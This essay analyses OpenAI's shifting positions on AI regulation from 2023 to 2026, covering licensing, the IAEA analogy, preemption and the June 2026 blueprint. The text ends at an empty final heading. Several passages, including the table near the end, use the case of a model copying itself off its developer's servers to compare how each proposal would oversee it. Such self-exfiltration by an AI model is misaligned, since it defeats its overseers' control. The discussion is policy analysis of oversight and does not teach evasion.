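# OpenAI's leaders on whether governments can govern superintelligence in time

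## What did OpenAI's leaders ask governments to do in 2023?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in 2015 with the stated aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI became widely known when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In May 2023, its leaders publicly asked governments to regulate the most powerful systems that OpenAI and its competitors were building.

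Two texts from May 2023 are the starting point for comparing OpenAI's requests over time. The first is Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. The second is *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post published on 22 May, which Altman, the chief executive, wrote with Brockman, the company's president, and Sutskever, then its chief scientist. Their requests have changed since then. In 2025 OpenAI asked Washington for federal preemption, meaning federal law that displaces state law on the same matter, and in 2026 Altman returned to the idea of international inspectors.

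Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in most domains; the post defines it as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time. A capability threshold is a level of ability, or of a stand-in such as computing power, above which special rules apply. Licensing means that a developer needs the government's permission to build or release a model, and that the government can refuse or withdraw that permission. Registration only requires the developer to tell the government what it is doing.

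### The Senate testimony

Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and industry critic. Senator Richard Durbin told them he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023).

Altman gave his fullest answer when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he asked for a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to have to pass a set of tests before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape from their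 developer's computers. His third request was for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

Altman (2023) had put the matter more mildly in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He suggested that the government "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" above a crucial threshold of capabilities, with incentives for compliance. A law that only required developers to register would have been consistent with that wording. He also called for internal and external testing before release, but he named no new agency, and internationally he proposed only "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms". At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that a nimble licensing agency would be the simplest way to regulate, and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic. Altman also mentioned the nuclear precedent there, in a reply to Senator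 Durbin.

Five weeks later he answered the senators' follow-up questions in writing. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, whereas in May he had presented such requirements as alternatives. He suggested that licence holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. He compared the idea to licences in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. His answer on what Congress should consider again left out the agency.

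Every version of OpenAI's 2023 position includes some kind of licensing. Altman himself proposed a licensing agency when answering questions, and did so readily and more than once. But for anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its position, the prepared text is a better guide to what the company had settled on.

When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, Altman replied that he wanted one for models approaching AGI, not for what models could do at the time. Senator Jon Ossoff then asked what the threshold should be. Altman said the easiest would be an amount of computing power, though the figure would have to change and might fall as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and suggested two capabilities off the cuff: manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs, and helping to create novel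 biological agents.

### The superintelligence post

Six days later the three founders wrote about future AI systems. They began by saying it was conceivable that within ten years such systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations of the day. This was a weak claim, and they gave no probability, but it set a horizon of 2033, whereas Altman had told Hirono that reaching AGI might take a long time.

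Next they asked for coordination among the leading developers, so that safety work and society could keep up. They suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or that the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. They proposed no figure for the limit and no unit for measuring it, which is a serious gap because capability is far harder for a regulator to measure than the number of chips.

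The organisation they had in mind resembled the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority. It would have the power to:

- inspect systems
- require audits
- test whether developers comply with safety standards
- restrict how widely a developer deploys a system, and set levels of security

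It would deal with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. The founders thought tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making the scheme workable.

They also proposed that companies first voluntarily adopt parts of what such an agency might one day require, and that individual countries then put the requirements into effect. The international authority would come "eventually". The founders gave no dates for these steps and did not say what would trigger the move from one to the next, although they forecast that superhuman systems could arrive within a decade.

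The founders wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to build models below the threshold free of this regime, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies, and feared that applying the same standards to weaker models would draw attention away from the strongest. They also asked for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design it.

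### Would inspectors need the surveillance that a ban would need?

Near the end of the post the founders explained why they were building this technology at all. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought that trying to stop it would be risky and difficult. Set out as premises, the argument about stopping runs as follows:

1. The benefits of superintelligence are tremendous, so the motive to build it will persist.
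2. The cost of building it falls each year.
3. The number of actors building it is rising rapidly.
4. It lies on the technological path that the world is already following.
5. Stopping it would therefore require something like a global surveillance regime.
6. Even that regime might not work.
7. So developers have to get it right.

Falling costs and a growing number of developers also make an inspectorate's job harder, because it has to find the efforts that nobody has declared. That looked manageable in 2023, when training a frontier model took a very large data centre full of specialised chips. Altman reminded Durbin how few competitive chips there were and how much power the United States had over the companies involved. Watching a few dozen sites would take far less surveillance than watching everybody. But if costs keep falling, a given level of capability needs less hardware every year,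 which is why Altman told Ossoff that a compute threshold might have to come down. Each time it does, inspectors have more and smaller sites to watch. If this continues for long enough, the inspectorate will need much the same surveillance that the founders thought a ban would need.

Developers who can get permission have less reason to hide than developers facing a ban. The yearly limit on capability growth would remove much of that advantage, because it would ban developers from going faster and somebody would have to check that they complied. An authority able to enforce the limit could also enforce a pause. Altman opposed a pause at the hearing, where senators asked him about an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He wanted audits and safety standards instead of a halt of fixed length, though he expected that developers would sometimes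 find something they did not understand and would need to stop. Senator Cory Booker thought the question was pointless because no body existed to enforce a pause.

So the argument gives good reason to doubt a permanent worldwide ban, but much less reason to think that inspection would be easy by comparison. It also suggests that if tracking works best while training is expensive and rare, the international authority should come early, whereas the founders had placed it last.

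### How far the nuclear model carries over

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953. Governments approved its statute in October 1956, and the IAEA began in July 1957, a little over three and a half years after the speech. At that pace, a body proposed in May 2023 would open around the end of 2026. The IAEA's wide inspection powers took longer, because they rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which came into force in 1970 and obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

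A state signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors compare the declared accounts with their own measurements, and they leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. If the accounts and measurements don't match, the agency's board can find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

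The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot make a state join, force its way into a building or punish anyone. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are also the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and they accept inspections only voluntarily. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty. This part of the model is awkward for AI, because the nuclear system puts the fewest limits on the leading nuclear powers, while an authority for superintelligence would have to bind the leaders in the field first.

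Quartz reported on the post in May 2023 and found little reassurance in the IAEA's record. The agency works with more than 170 member countries, but North Korea, which joined in 1974, left in 1994 and has expelled inspectors. In 2019 the director general, Yukiya Amano, said that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, included the IAEA among regulators with five failures for every success. He warned that companies would easily outmaneuver an AI agency that lacked its own scientific expertise.

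Durbin also pointed out that government had been involved in nuclear work from the start, at least in the United States, whereas AI had been developed privately and had no obvious boundary. Nuclear inspectors deal with states that own or closely control the material. AI inspectors would need a right to enter companies, which only national laws can give them, so the international stage of the founders' sequence depends on the national one. Altman answered that the United States could use its power over the companies and the chip supply to set standards that other countries would have to work with. He granted that the idea "sounds naive". His answer is fair as long as the United States keeps its power over the leading firms and the chips.

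Copying is the harder problem, because a trained model is a file of numbers, known as weights, which can be duplicated easily, unlike plutonium. Anyone who obtains a stolen or published copy has the model without having to train it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so inspectors who watch large data centres could miss the copy. Altman plainly had this risk in mind, since his own example of a dangerous capability was a model that copies itself to outside computers. He also told the Senate that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, its main investor. Nuclear-style oversight therefore suits the training of frontier models, which is large and visible, better than it suits their spread. Only one power on the founders' list, "levels of security", addresses that spread.

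### The charge that licensing would protect OpenAI

Within days, critics objected that the rules would benefit OpenAI, the company asking for them. This risk is known as regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator or bends the rules to keep competitors out. Marcus supported creating an agency, but warned at the hearing that the rules might look like action while imposing requirements that only big companies could meet. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are meant to regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead.

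Outside the Senate, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours free markets, told the Washington Examiner that a new agency would be extremely costly for startups, which might lack the time and money for the legal process. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* described the testimony as a request for protection from open-source rivals, and The Dispatch's *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation* said it fit a long history of established firms demanding regulation. In September the venture investor Bill Gurley compared Altman's Senate appearance to lobbying he had seen in his own career, Fortune (2023) reported. His firm had backed a company whose equipment let cities offer free wi-fi, but then lobbyists for Verizon and Comcast pushed bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect those two companies. After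 describing this, Gurley showed a headline about Altman's appearance.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Verge that licensing could turn into a "superficial checkbox exercise", after which companies would carry on as before and face no real liability. On her account, this would mainly harm the public rather than startups.

OpenAI answers the charge that it wanted regulation to hold back smaller competitors by pointing to the exemption it proposed for them. Altman told Senator Peter Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that a burden a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not would be a danger. He also warned against slowing American industry until China pulled ahead, a worry that had moved to the front of his testimony by May 2025, according to Fortune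 (2025). The simplest form of the charge also doesn't easily explain why the witness from IBM, a far older incumbent, argued against a new agency. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, said that Altman's sincerity about the risks was plain to anyone sitting next to him.

Even if the proposal was sincere, a licence could reduce competition, and the exemption only partly addresses this because it protects small developers only while they stay small. The economist Joshua Gans, setting out the case that the proposal was a ploy, pointed out that startups begin small and then scale up, so investors would price in the delay and risk of a later licence, on criteria that incumbents had helped to write. A newcomer would face the rule just as it became a rival. Altman told Booker that only a small number of companies could train true frontier models, because of the resources required. If he was right, a licence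 would exclude few firms that could otherwise afford to compete. But the post also describes falling costs and a growing number of developers, and under those conditions the licence would become the main remaining barrier.

Much therefore depended on the threshold, which nobody had specified. Quartz noted that it was unclear which models the exemption covered. In his June answers, Altman said the open questions included how to define the models that would need a licence and how to avoid burdening smaller firms with unnecessary regulation.

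## Did OpenAI reverse its position on regulation by 2025?

By the spring of 2025 OpenAI had stopped calling for government licensing of AI. It asked the federal government for voluntary cooperation and for protection from state laws, and Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval for AI would be disastrous. This was a real change from OpenAI's position in May 2023, but some of the episodes that critics cite as evidence of the change fit the earlier position fairly well. The earliest of them began before Altman first testified.

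### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Its strictest requirements, such as traceability and human oversight, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels and said they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. OpenAI followed up in September with a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) obtained records of the lobbying through freedom of information requests and published the white paper in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

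OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It wanted the EU to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work, and said that labelling AI content would be enough. It also asked the EU to exempt some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and to let it make safety updates without a long official assessment.

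The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it gave the makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. OpenAI supported the "foundation models" category. It is hard to judge how much OpenAI influenced the outcome, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes.

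Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now read the white paper for Perrigo. He said it was confusing that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted about its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal.

The lobbying is weak evidence of a reversal, because most of it came before the 2023 testimony and concerned products that the founders' later exemption for weaker models would have covered. Leufer's complaint is more useful, because it describes a company that resists a specific rule for its current products while endorsing a general rule for products it may build later. In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might cease operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU AI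 Act, but he soon withdrew the warning.

### The letter against SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt and publish safety protocols. It would also have protected whistleblowers and let the state attorney general act against companies. On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed the bill in a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener.

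In the letter, OpenAI (2024), Kwon mainly argued that the dangers the bill addressed, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, were matters of national security. He said federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that competition from states would spread scarce experts more thinly. He added that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that companies might leave California. He accepted state laws on narrower subjects, including deepfakes and bias in hiring.

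Wiener answered that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, as Kwon objected to state bodies overseeing the safety protocols but not to what the protocols would contain.

He also wrote that OpenAI supported federal regulation, and he endorsed three bills in Congress: one to establish the new US AI Safety Institute in law, one to widen access to research resources and one on AI education. He praised President Biden's executive order on AI and companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. None of these included a licence of the kind Altman had proposed fifteen months earlier.

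William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, replied on 23 August in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). They argued that OpenAI had already promised voluntarily to do most of what the bill required, and that the threat to leave California made little sense because the bill would apply to anyone doing business there, wherever they were based. They contrasted OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance.

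Their best point was that Congress showed no sign of passing meaningful rules soon, and could override the California law if it ever did. A state law therefore would not have blocked a national one. Kwon could still fairly object to the cost of complying with differing state laws in the meantime, but that is a much smaller objection than the one he led with. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then convened an expert group on frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

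### The bargain OpenAI offered in March 2025

After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the White House invited proposals for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs sent the company's submission on 13 March, and its first section was titled "Preemption" (Lehane, 2025).

Lehane proposed a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies, run by the Commerce Department and perhaps built out of the AI Safety Institute. Companies would work with it on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". They would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities, and could test models on secure federal premises. In return, the government would offer:

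- classified intelligence about threats, and tools for dealing with them
- an easier path to government contracts
- strong protection for any information that companies shared
- liability protections, "including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security"

Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such a regulation. He offered preemption only to "participating companies", so it would have worked as a safe harbour from state rules for developers that joined the federal scheme. This would have given companies a strong reason to join. But it could also have freed them from binding state rules without imposing any binding federal ones, because Lehane set no test that a participant had to pass, gave the federal office no power to delay a release, and proposed no penalty for a company that took the protection and then shared very little.

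OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would "require an act of Congress". The White House could therefore set up the voluntary partnership on its own authority, but not preemption, which OpenAI had put first. The shorter summary that OpenAI (2025) posted the same day mentioned voluntary partnership and burdensome state laws but left out the liability protections.

Lehane justified the exchange partly by noting that states had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, a patchwork he warned could bog down innovation. But that figure counts proposals rather than laws, and it covers AI bills on every subject, whereas the preemption clause concerned only frontier model security. It is therefore weak evidence of how many conflicting safety rules a frontier developer would face.

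His other argument was competition with China. The Chinese Communist Party wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, he wrote, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model showed that the American lead was narrow. State laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so Chinese developers would gain from them. But the same is true of nearly any domestic safety rule. A federal licence of the kind Altman requested in 2023 would also burden OpenAI more than DeepSeek. Anyone who finds the argument decisive against SB 1047 should also have seen it as a serious objection to licensing.

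The submission did call for some binding rules. Lehane wanted strict controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and security conditions on the countries that bought American ones. For American developers of the most capable systems, he offered only the general principle that they should have freedom in exchange for following "common-sense technical standards" and being held accountable when they don't. He proposed no body or law to hold them accountable. The submission therefore kept nothing binding on frontier safety from the 2023 proposals.

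### Altman's testimony in May 2025

On 8 May Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had opened the hearing by attacking European regulation. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

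Some coverage made Altman's answer to Cruz sound worse than it was. Cruz had asked about government approval, not testing by developers. The summary in Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* nevertheless described Altman as rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that summary in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and asked whether the plan was for developers not to vet their systems. But Altman told another senator that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process and had found many things to improve.

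Even read accurately, Altman's answer to Cruz conflicts with his 2023 testimony, because a licence that depends on a model passing tests is a form of prior approval. Cruz's wording was loaded, but Altman could have accepted it and still made an exception for the most capable systems, as he had with Senator Hirono two years earlier. He made no exception, and went on to talk about training data, chips, infrastructure and the danger that people would turn to foreign products if rules held American ones back.

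Altman was also cautious about much milder measures. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for AI. The other three said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He was nervous about "standards being set too early" and wanted the industry to work them out first, so that a government body could then adopt them. He told Senator Cynthia Lummis that complying with 50 different sets of state rules would be very difficult, and that one light-touch federal framework would be fine.

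When Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was sufficient for now, Altman said no and added that some policy was good. But he said policy could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of that "as I have learned more about how the world works". He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk.

Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, noted that Altman said little about safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023. She also reported that about half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024. The contrast with 2023 is fair, though Altman's prepared statement included a passage on safety and he ended one answer with a call for "humility and some caution".

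Elsewhere in the prepared statement, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. This is the most awkward line for him because, by his own forecast, the models he said in 2023 should require licences were less than four years away.

### The moratorium, the super PAC and SB 53

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. The Senate drafted a version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, but on 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

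OpenAI wanted much of what the moratorium would have done, but to say that the company campaigned for it would go too far. The March submission predates the proposal, and Lehane did not mention the moratorium when he wrote to Newsom in August. Near the end of the May hearing, Cruz asked Altman whether he would support a ten-year "learning period" for the states or another form of federal preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded great to him. He thus supported preemption in general without committing to the moratorium. The vote also showed how hard it would be to get the act of Congress that Lehane's footnote called for, at least without a federal safety law in exchange.

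In August 2025 Brockman, who co-wrote the 2023 post, joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in launching a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began with more than $100 million in commitments to fight AI regulation that its backers thought excessive. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law for frontier models.

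Brockman backed the committee as an individual, so his support is weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than a signed company letter. But he is OpenAI's president, and Lehane reportedly helped set up the committee, so it is not fully separate from the company. The spending is also hard to explain as just a preference for federal over state rules, because Bores was running for Congress.

OpenAI's own approach to the states was more conciliatory by then. California's legislature was considering SB 53, a successor to SB 1047 that drew on the work of Newsom's expert group. The bill would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it would protect whistleblowers. On 11 August, Lehane (2025) suggested an alternative in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, without naming the bill. He suggested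 to Newsom that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

The Code of Practice sets out how makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and had also committed to letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, evaluate its models for national security risks. The letter went further than the March submission because one of the two routes used a framework backed by binding law.

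The weakness in Lehane's proposal was that a developer could skip the European route and rely on a voluntary agreement with CAISI, which it could leave. Even the European route depended on signing the code, and Lehane did not ask California to check whether signatories followed it. He also conceded that the code's requirements were similar to many that California was considering. If so, complying with SB 53 as well would have added little work, and his proposal would mainly have freed companies from enforcement by California.

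In its post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures and again called for clear national standards. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) said one reason was that the federal government had failed to enact a comprehensive AI policy.

### How well the replies stand up

In August 2024, before most of this happened, Saunders and Kokotajlo accused Altman of reversing his position. He had repeatedly called for regulation, they wrote, and "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." Their case grew stronger in 2025, when OpenAI went from opposing a particular state bill to asking for protection from all such bills, with only voluntary cooperation in their place, while Altman was predicting AGI within one presidential term.

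One defence is that the founders never wanted to burden ordinary models, as they said in 2023. This answers the complaint about Brussels well, because OpenAI was arguing over GPT-3 there. It works less well for SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and so already spared small developers. It fails for the March submission, in which Lehane sought relief from state rules on frontier model security. Those rules by definition apply to the most capable systems, for which Altman had wanted a licence.

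OpenAI can also say that it always preferred national rules to state ones, and the record supports this. Every proposal its leaders made in 2023 was for a national or international body, and Kwon's 2024 letter was consistent with those proposals. So opposing SB 1047 was not in itself a reversal. But a company that rejects state rules because it thinks the federal government should make them needs to propose federal rules, and in March 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary programme. It did not call for mandatory federal rules until its June 2026 blueprint.

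The remaining defence, that politics had changed, explains the most. Lehane opened his submission by quoting Trump's executive order on American dominance in AI. At the May hearing, Cruz attacked even government "guidance documents" as Orwellian, and Schatz, a Democrat, said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style preapproval. A company that asked for a licensing agency at that hearing would probably have made no progress.

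Even if strict regulation had poor prospects, OpenAI could have asked for a modest binding rule, such as a duty to report dangerous capabilities to the federal office it wanted to create. Instead it asked for relief from rules that states might impose. The defence also casts doubt on the earlier testimony. If OpenAI tailored its requests to a deregulating Washington in 2025, it may also have tailored them to the worried senators of 2023, who were offering Altman an agency before he asked for one.

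Altman's answer to Schatz suggests a simpler explanation, that he changed his mind. He said he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. That is a respectable reason to change position, but by giving it he admitted that his position had changed. He did not say what he had learned since 2023 that made licensing the most powerful systems a worse idea.

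## What powers would OpenAI's 2026 proposals give the US government?

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules on frontier models in a nine-page blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Less than fifteen months earlier, it had asked Washington for a voluntary programme. The new proposals would give the federal government the right to examine the most capable models before release and would require developers to submit to outside audits. They would not let the government stop a release, a power that was the main feature of the licence Altman had requested in 2023.

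In April, OpenAI had published a broader paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, whose safety ideas included playbooks for containing dangerous models and new approaches to international coordination. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, used the phrase "regulatory nihilism" about that paper. The phrase does not fit the June blueprint well, because the blueprint contains a long list of binding duties.

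### Building a federal law from three state laws

OpenAI calls its route to a federal law "reverse federalism". Under this plan, states pass similar safety laws, Congress adopts what they have in common, and federal law then overrides state rules on the same risks. The common provisions come from three state laws. California's SB 53 established the disclosure rules, New York's RAISE Act showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois's SB 315 added independent verification, according to Lehane (2026) in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

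SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a serious incident. The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

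OpenAI credited the states with helping to "develop and test" these ideas, but the states had done little testing by June 2026. Only California's law was in force then, and it was five months old. Illinois did not enact SB 315 until July, and both SB 315 and the RAISE Act take effect in January 2027. The three laws show what legislatures will pass, but it is too early to tell whether the rules work.

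Under the federal law that OpenAI proposed, developers would have to:

- evaluate their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up or carrying out the development of more capable ones)
- put safeguards in place and explain why any remaining risk is acceptable
- publish their safety frameworks and reports on how they apply them
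- hire an independent auditor every year
- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models
- secure unreleased model weights and protect whistleblowers

Companies that failed to comply would face "enforceable consequences". OpenAI also wrote that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors", a change from March 2025, when it asked for liability protections for companies that joined its voluntary scheme.

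In return, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework was "in place". The framework could count as in place when Congress passes the law, or only when there are evaluators and auditors able to do the work. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, identified this as the main hazard. Congress can override state law with one sentence, but developing the tests and definitions and certifying assessors will take years. If preemption came first, the state rules would end before the federal ones could work.

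The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. It would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write the detailed rules on safety frameworks and on licensing outside verifiers. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), doesn't mention a similar delay for the bar on states, so it could take effect before those rules are written.

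Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, called the blueprint "highly reasonable" and said he would seriously consider a deal along these lines. But he thought million-dollar fines were too small to force compliance, and worried that the administration might enforce the law selectively or not at all. He expected Congress to weaken state laws that were already compromises, and feared that people would then treat the problem as solved.

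His most important objection was to the breadth of preemption. If Congress preempted every state law on frontier risk and then never legislated on it again, the country would have given up a lot in exchange for modest transparency rules. He preferred to preempt only the kinds of state rule that the federal law also contained. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this because it preempts by type of rule. OpenAI's wording preempts by type of risk, so it could also block a state rule on containing dangerous models, even if federal law had no equivalent.

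### An evaluator that cannot block a release

OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI a permanent institution with its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. CAISI would also certify private assessors, who would periodically examine developers above certain capability thresholds. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the law would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release.

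CAISI could then recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Altman made the same distinction in Washington that week. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with his message, he urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval and instead fund more testing at the Commerce Department. He wanted the government to add scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

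OpenAI wanted CAISI to start as an adviser mainly because it first needs technical skill and credibility. The company argued that Congress should add responsibilities gradually, each with the staff and money to carry it out. Policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI thought might become the defining safety issue of the decade. The company also preferred several sources of expertise to a "single institutional gatekeeper". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency was the way to stop evaluation from turning into licensing.

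This is a good reason not to give CAISI a veto on its first day, since an agency that cannot judge models well would either approve everything or delay models for bad reasons. It is not a reason to withhold the veto permanently. OpenAI said the agency should be able to take on new responsibilities, but named no stage at which it would gain a veto. Under this design, each company would still decide whether to release its own models, which is hard to reconcile with the blueprint's opening, where OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company.

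The deadline is sensible because an understaffed office could otherwise delay a model indefinitely. But as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out, it means the evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. A developer could also release a model on the due date even if the unfinished tests were going badly. A short extension for models that had already shown warning signs would fix this without letting CAISI block a release for as long as it wanted.

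The institute also noted that OpenAI did not define "severe risk", although several of the duties depend on it. For comparison, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure, the government still had not settled which incidents must be reported. The institute also questioned the plan to build a private assessment industry from scratch, suggesting that government assessors might be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

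### A model that can copy itself out of its developer's servers

Suppose testers find, shortly before release, that a new model can copy itself to outside computers, an example Altman gave in 2023 of a dangerous capability. The outcome depends heavily on which of OpenAI's three proposals is in force.

| Proposal | Who learns of the finding | Who decides on release | Who can stop release |
|---|---|---|---|
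| 2023 licence | The developer, independent auditors and the licensing agency | The agency | The agency, by refusing or withdrawing the licence |
| 2025 voluntary scheme | The developer, and a federal office if the developer has joined and chooses to share the finding | The developer | Only the developer |
| 2026 blueprint | The developer, CAISI if it finds the ability in time, and the public once the developer publishes the findings | The developer, after CAISI recommends changes | Only the developer |

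The blueprint improves on the 2025 scheme mainly by requiring the finding to be made public. A developer that released the model anyway would do so despite CAISI's public warning. It could face penalties for inadequate safeguards and lawsuits if the model caused severe harm, and few companies would take that risk lightly. But penalties and lawsuits come after the harm, and a company may not be able to retrieve a model that has already spread. Even the blueprint's ban on federal agencies using unevaluated models would not clearly help, because it requires only that a model has been evaluated, and this model would already have met that requirement.

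A model like this is also dangerous before anyone releases it. Altman's licence would have covered building the model, so the agency could have intervened during development. CAISI's mandatory evaluation would begin only when the developer wanted to release the model publicly. The private assessors would examine internal use, security and monitoring, but they would report to CAISI, which could not order the developer to do anything. The duty to report incidents covers deployed models, so the developer might not have to report an escape during testing.

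### What the government did without a new law

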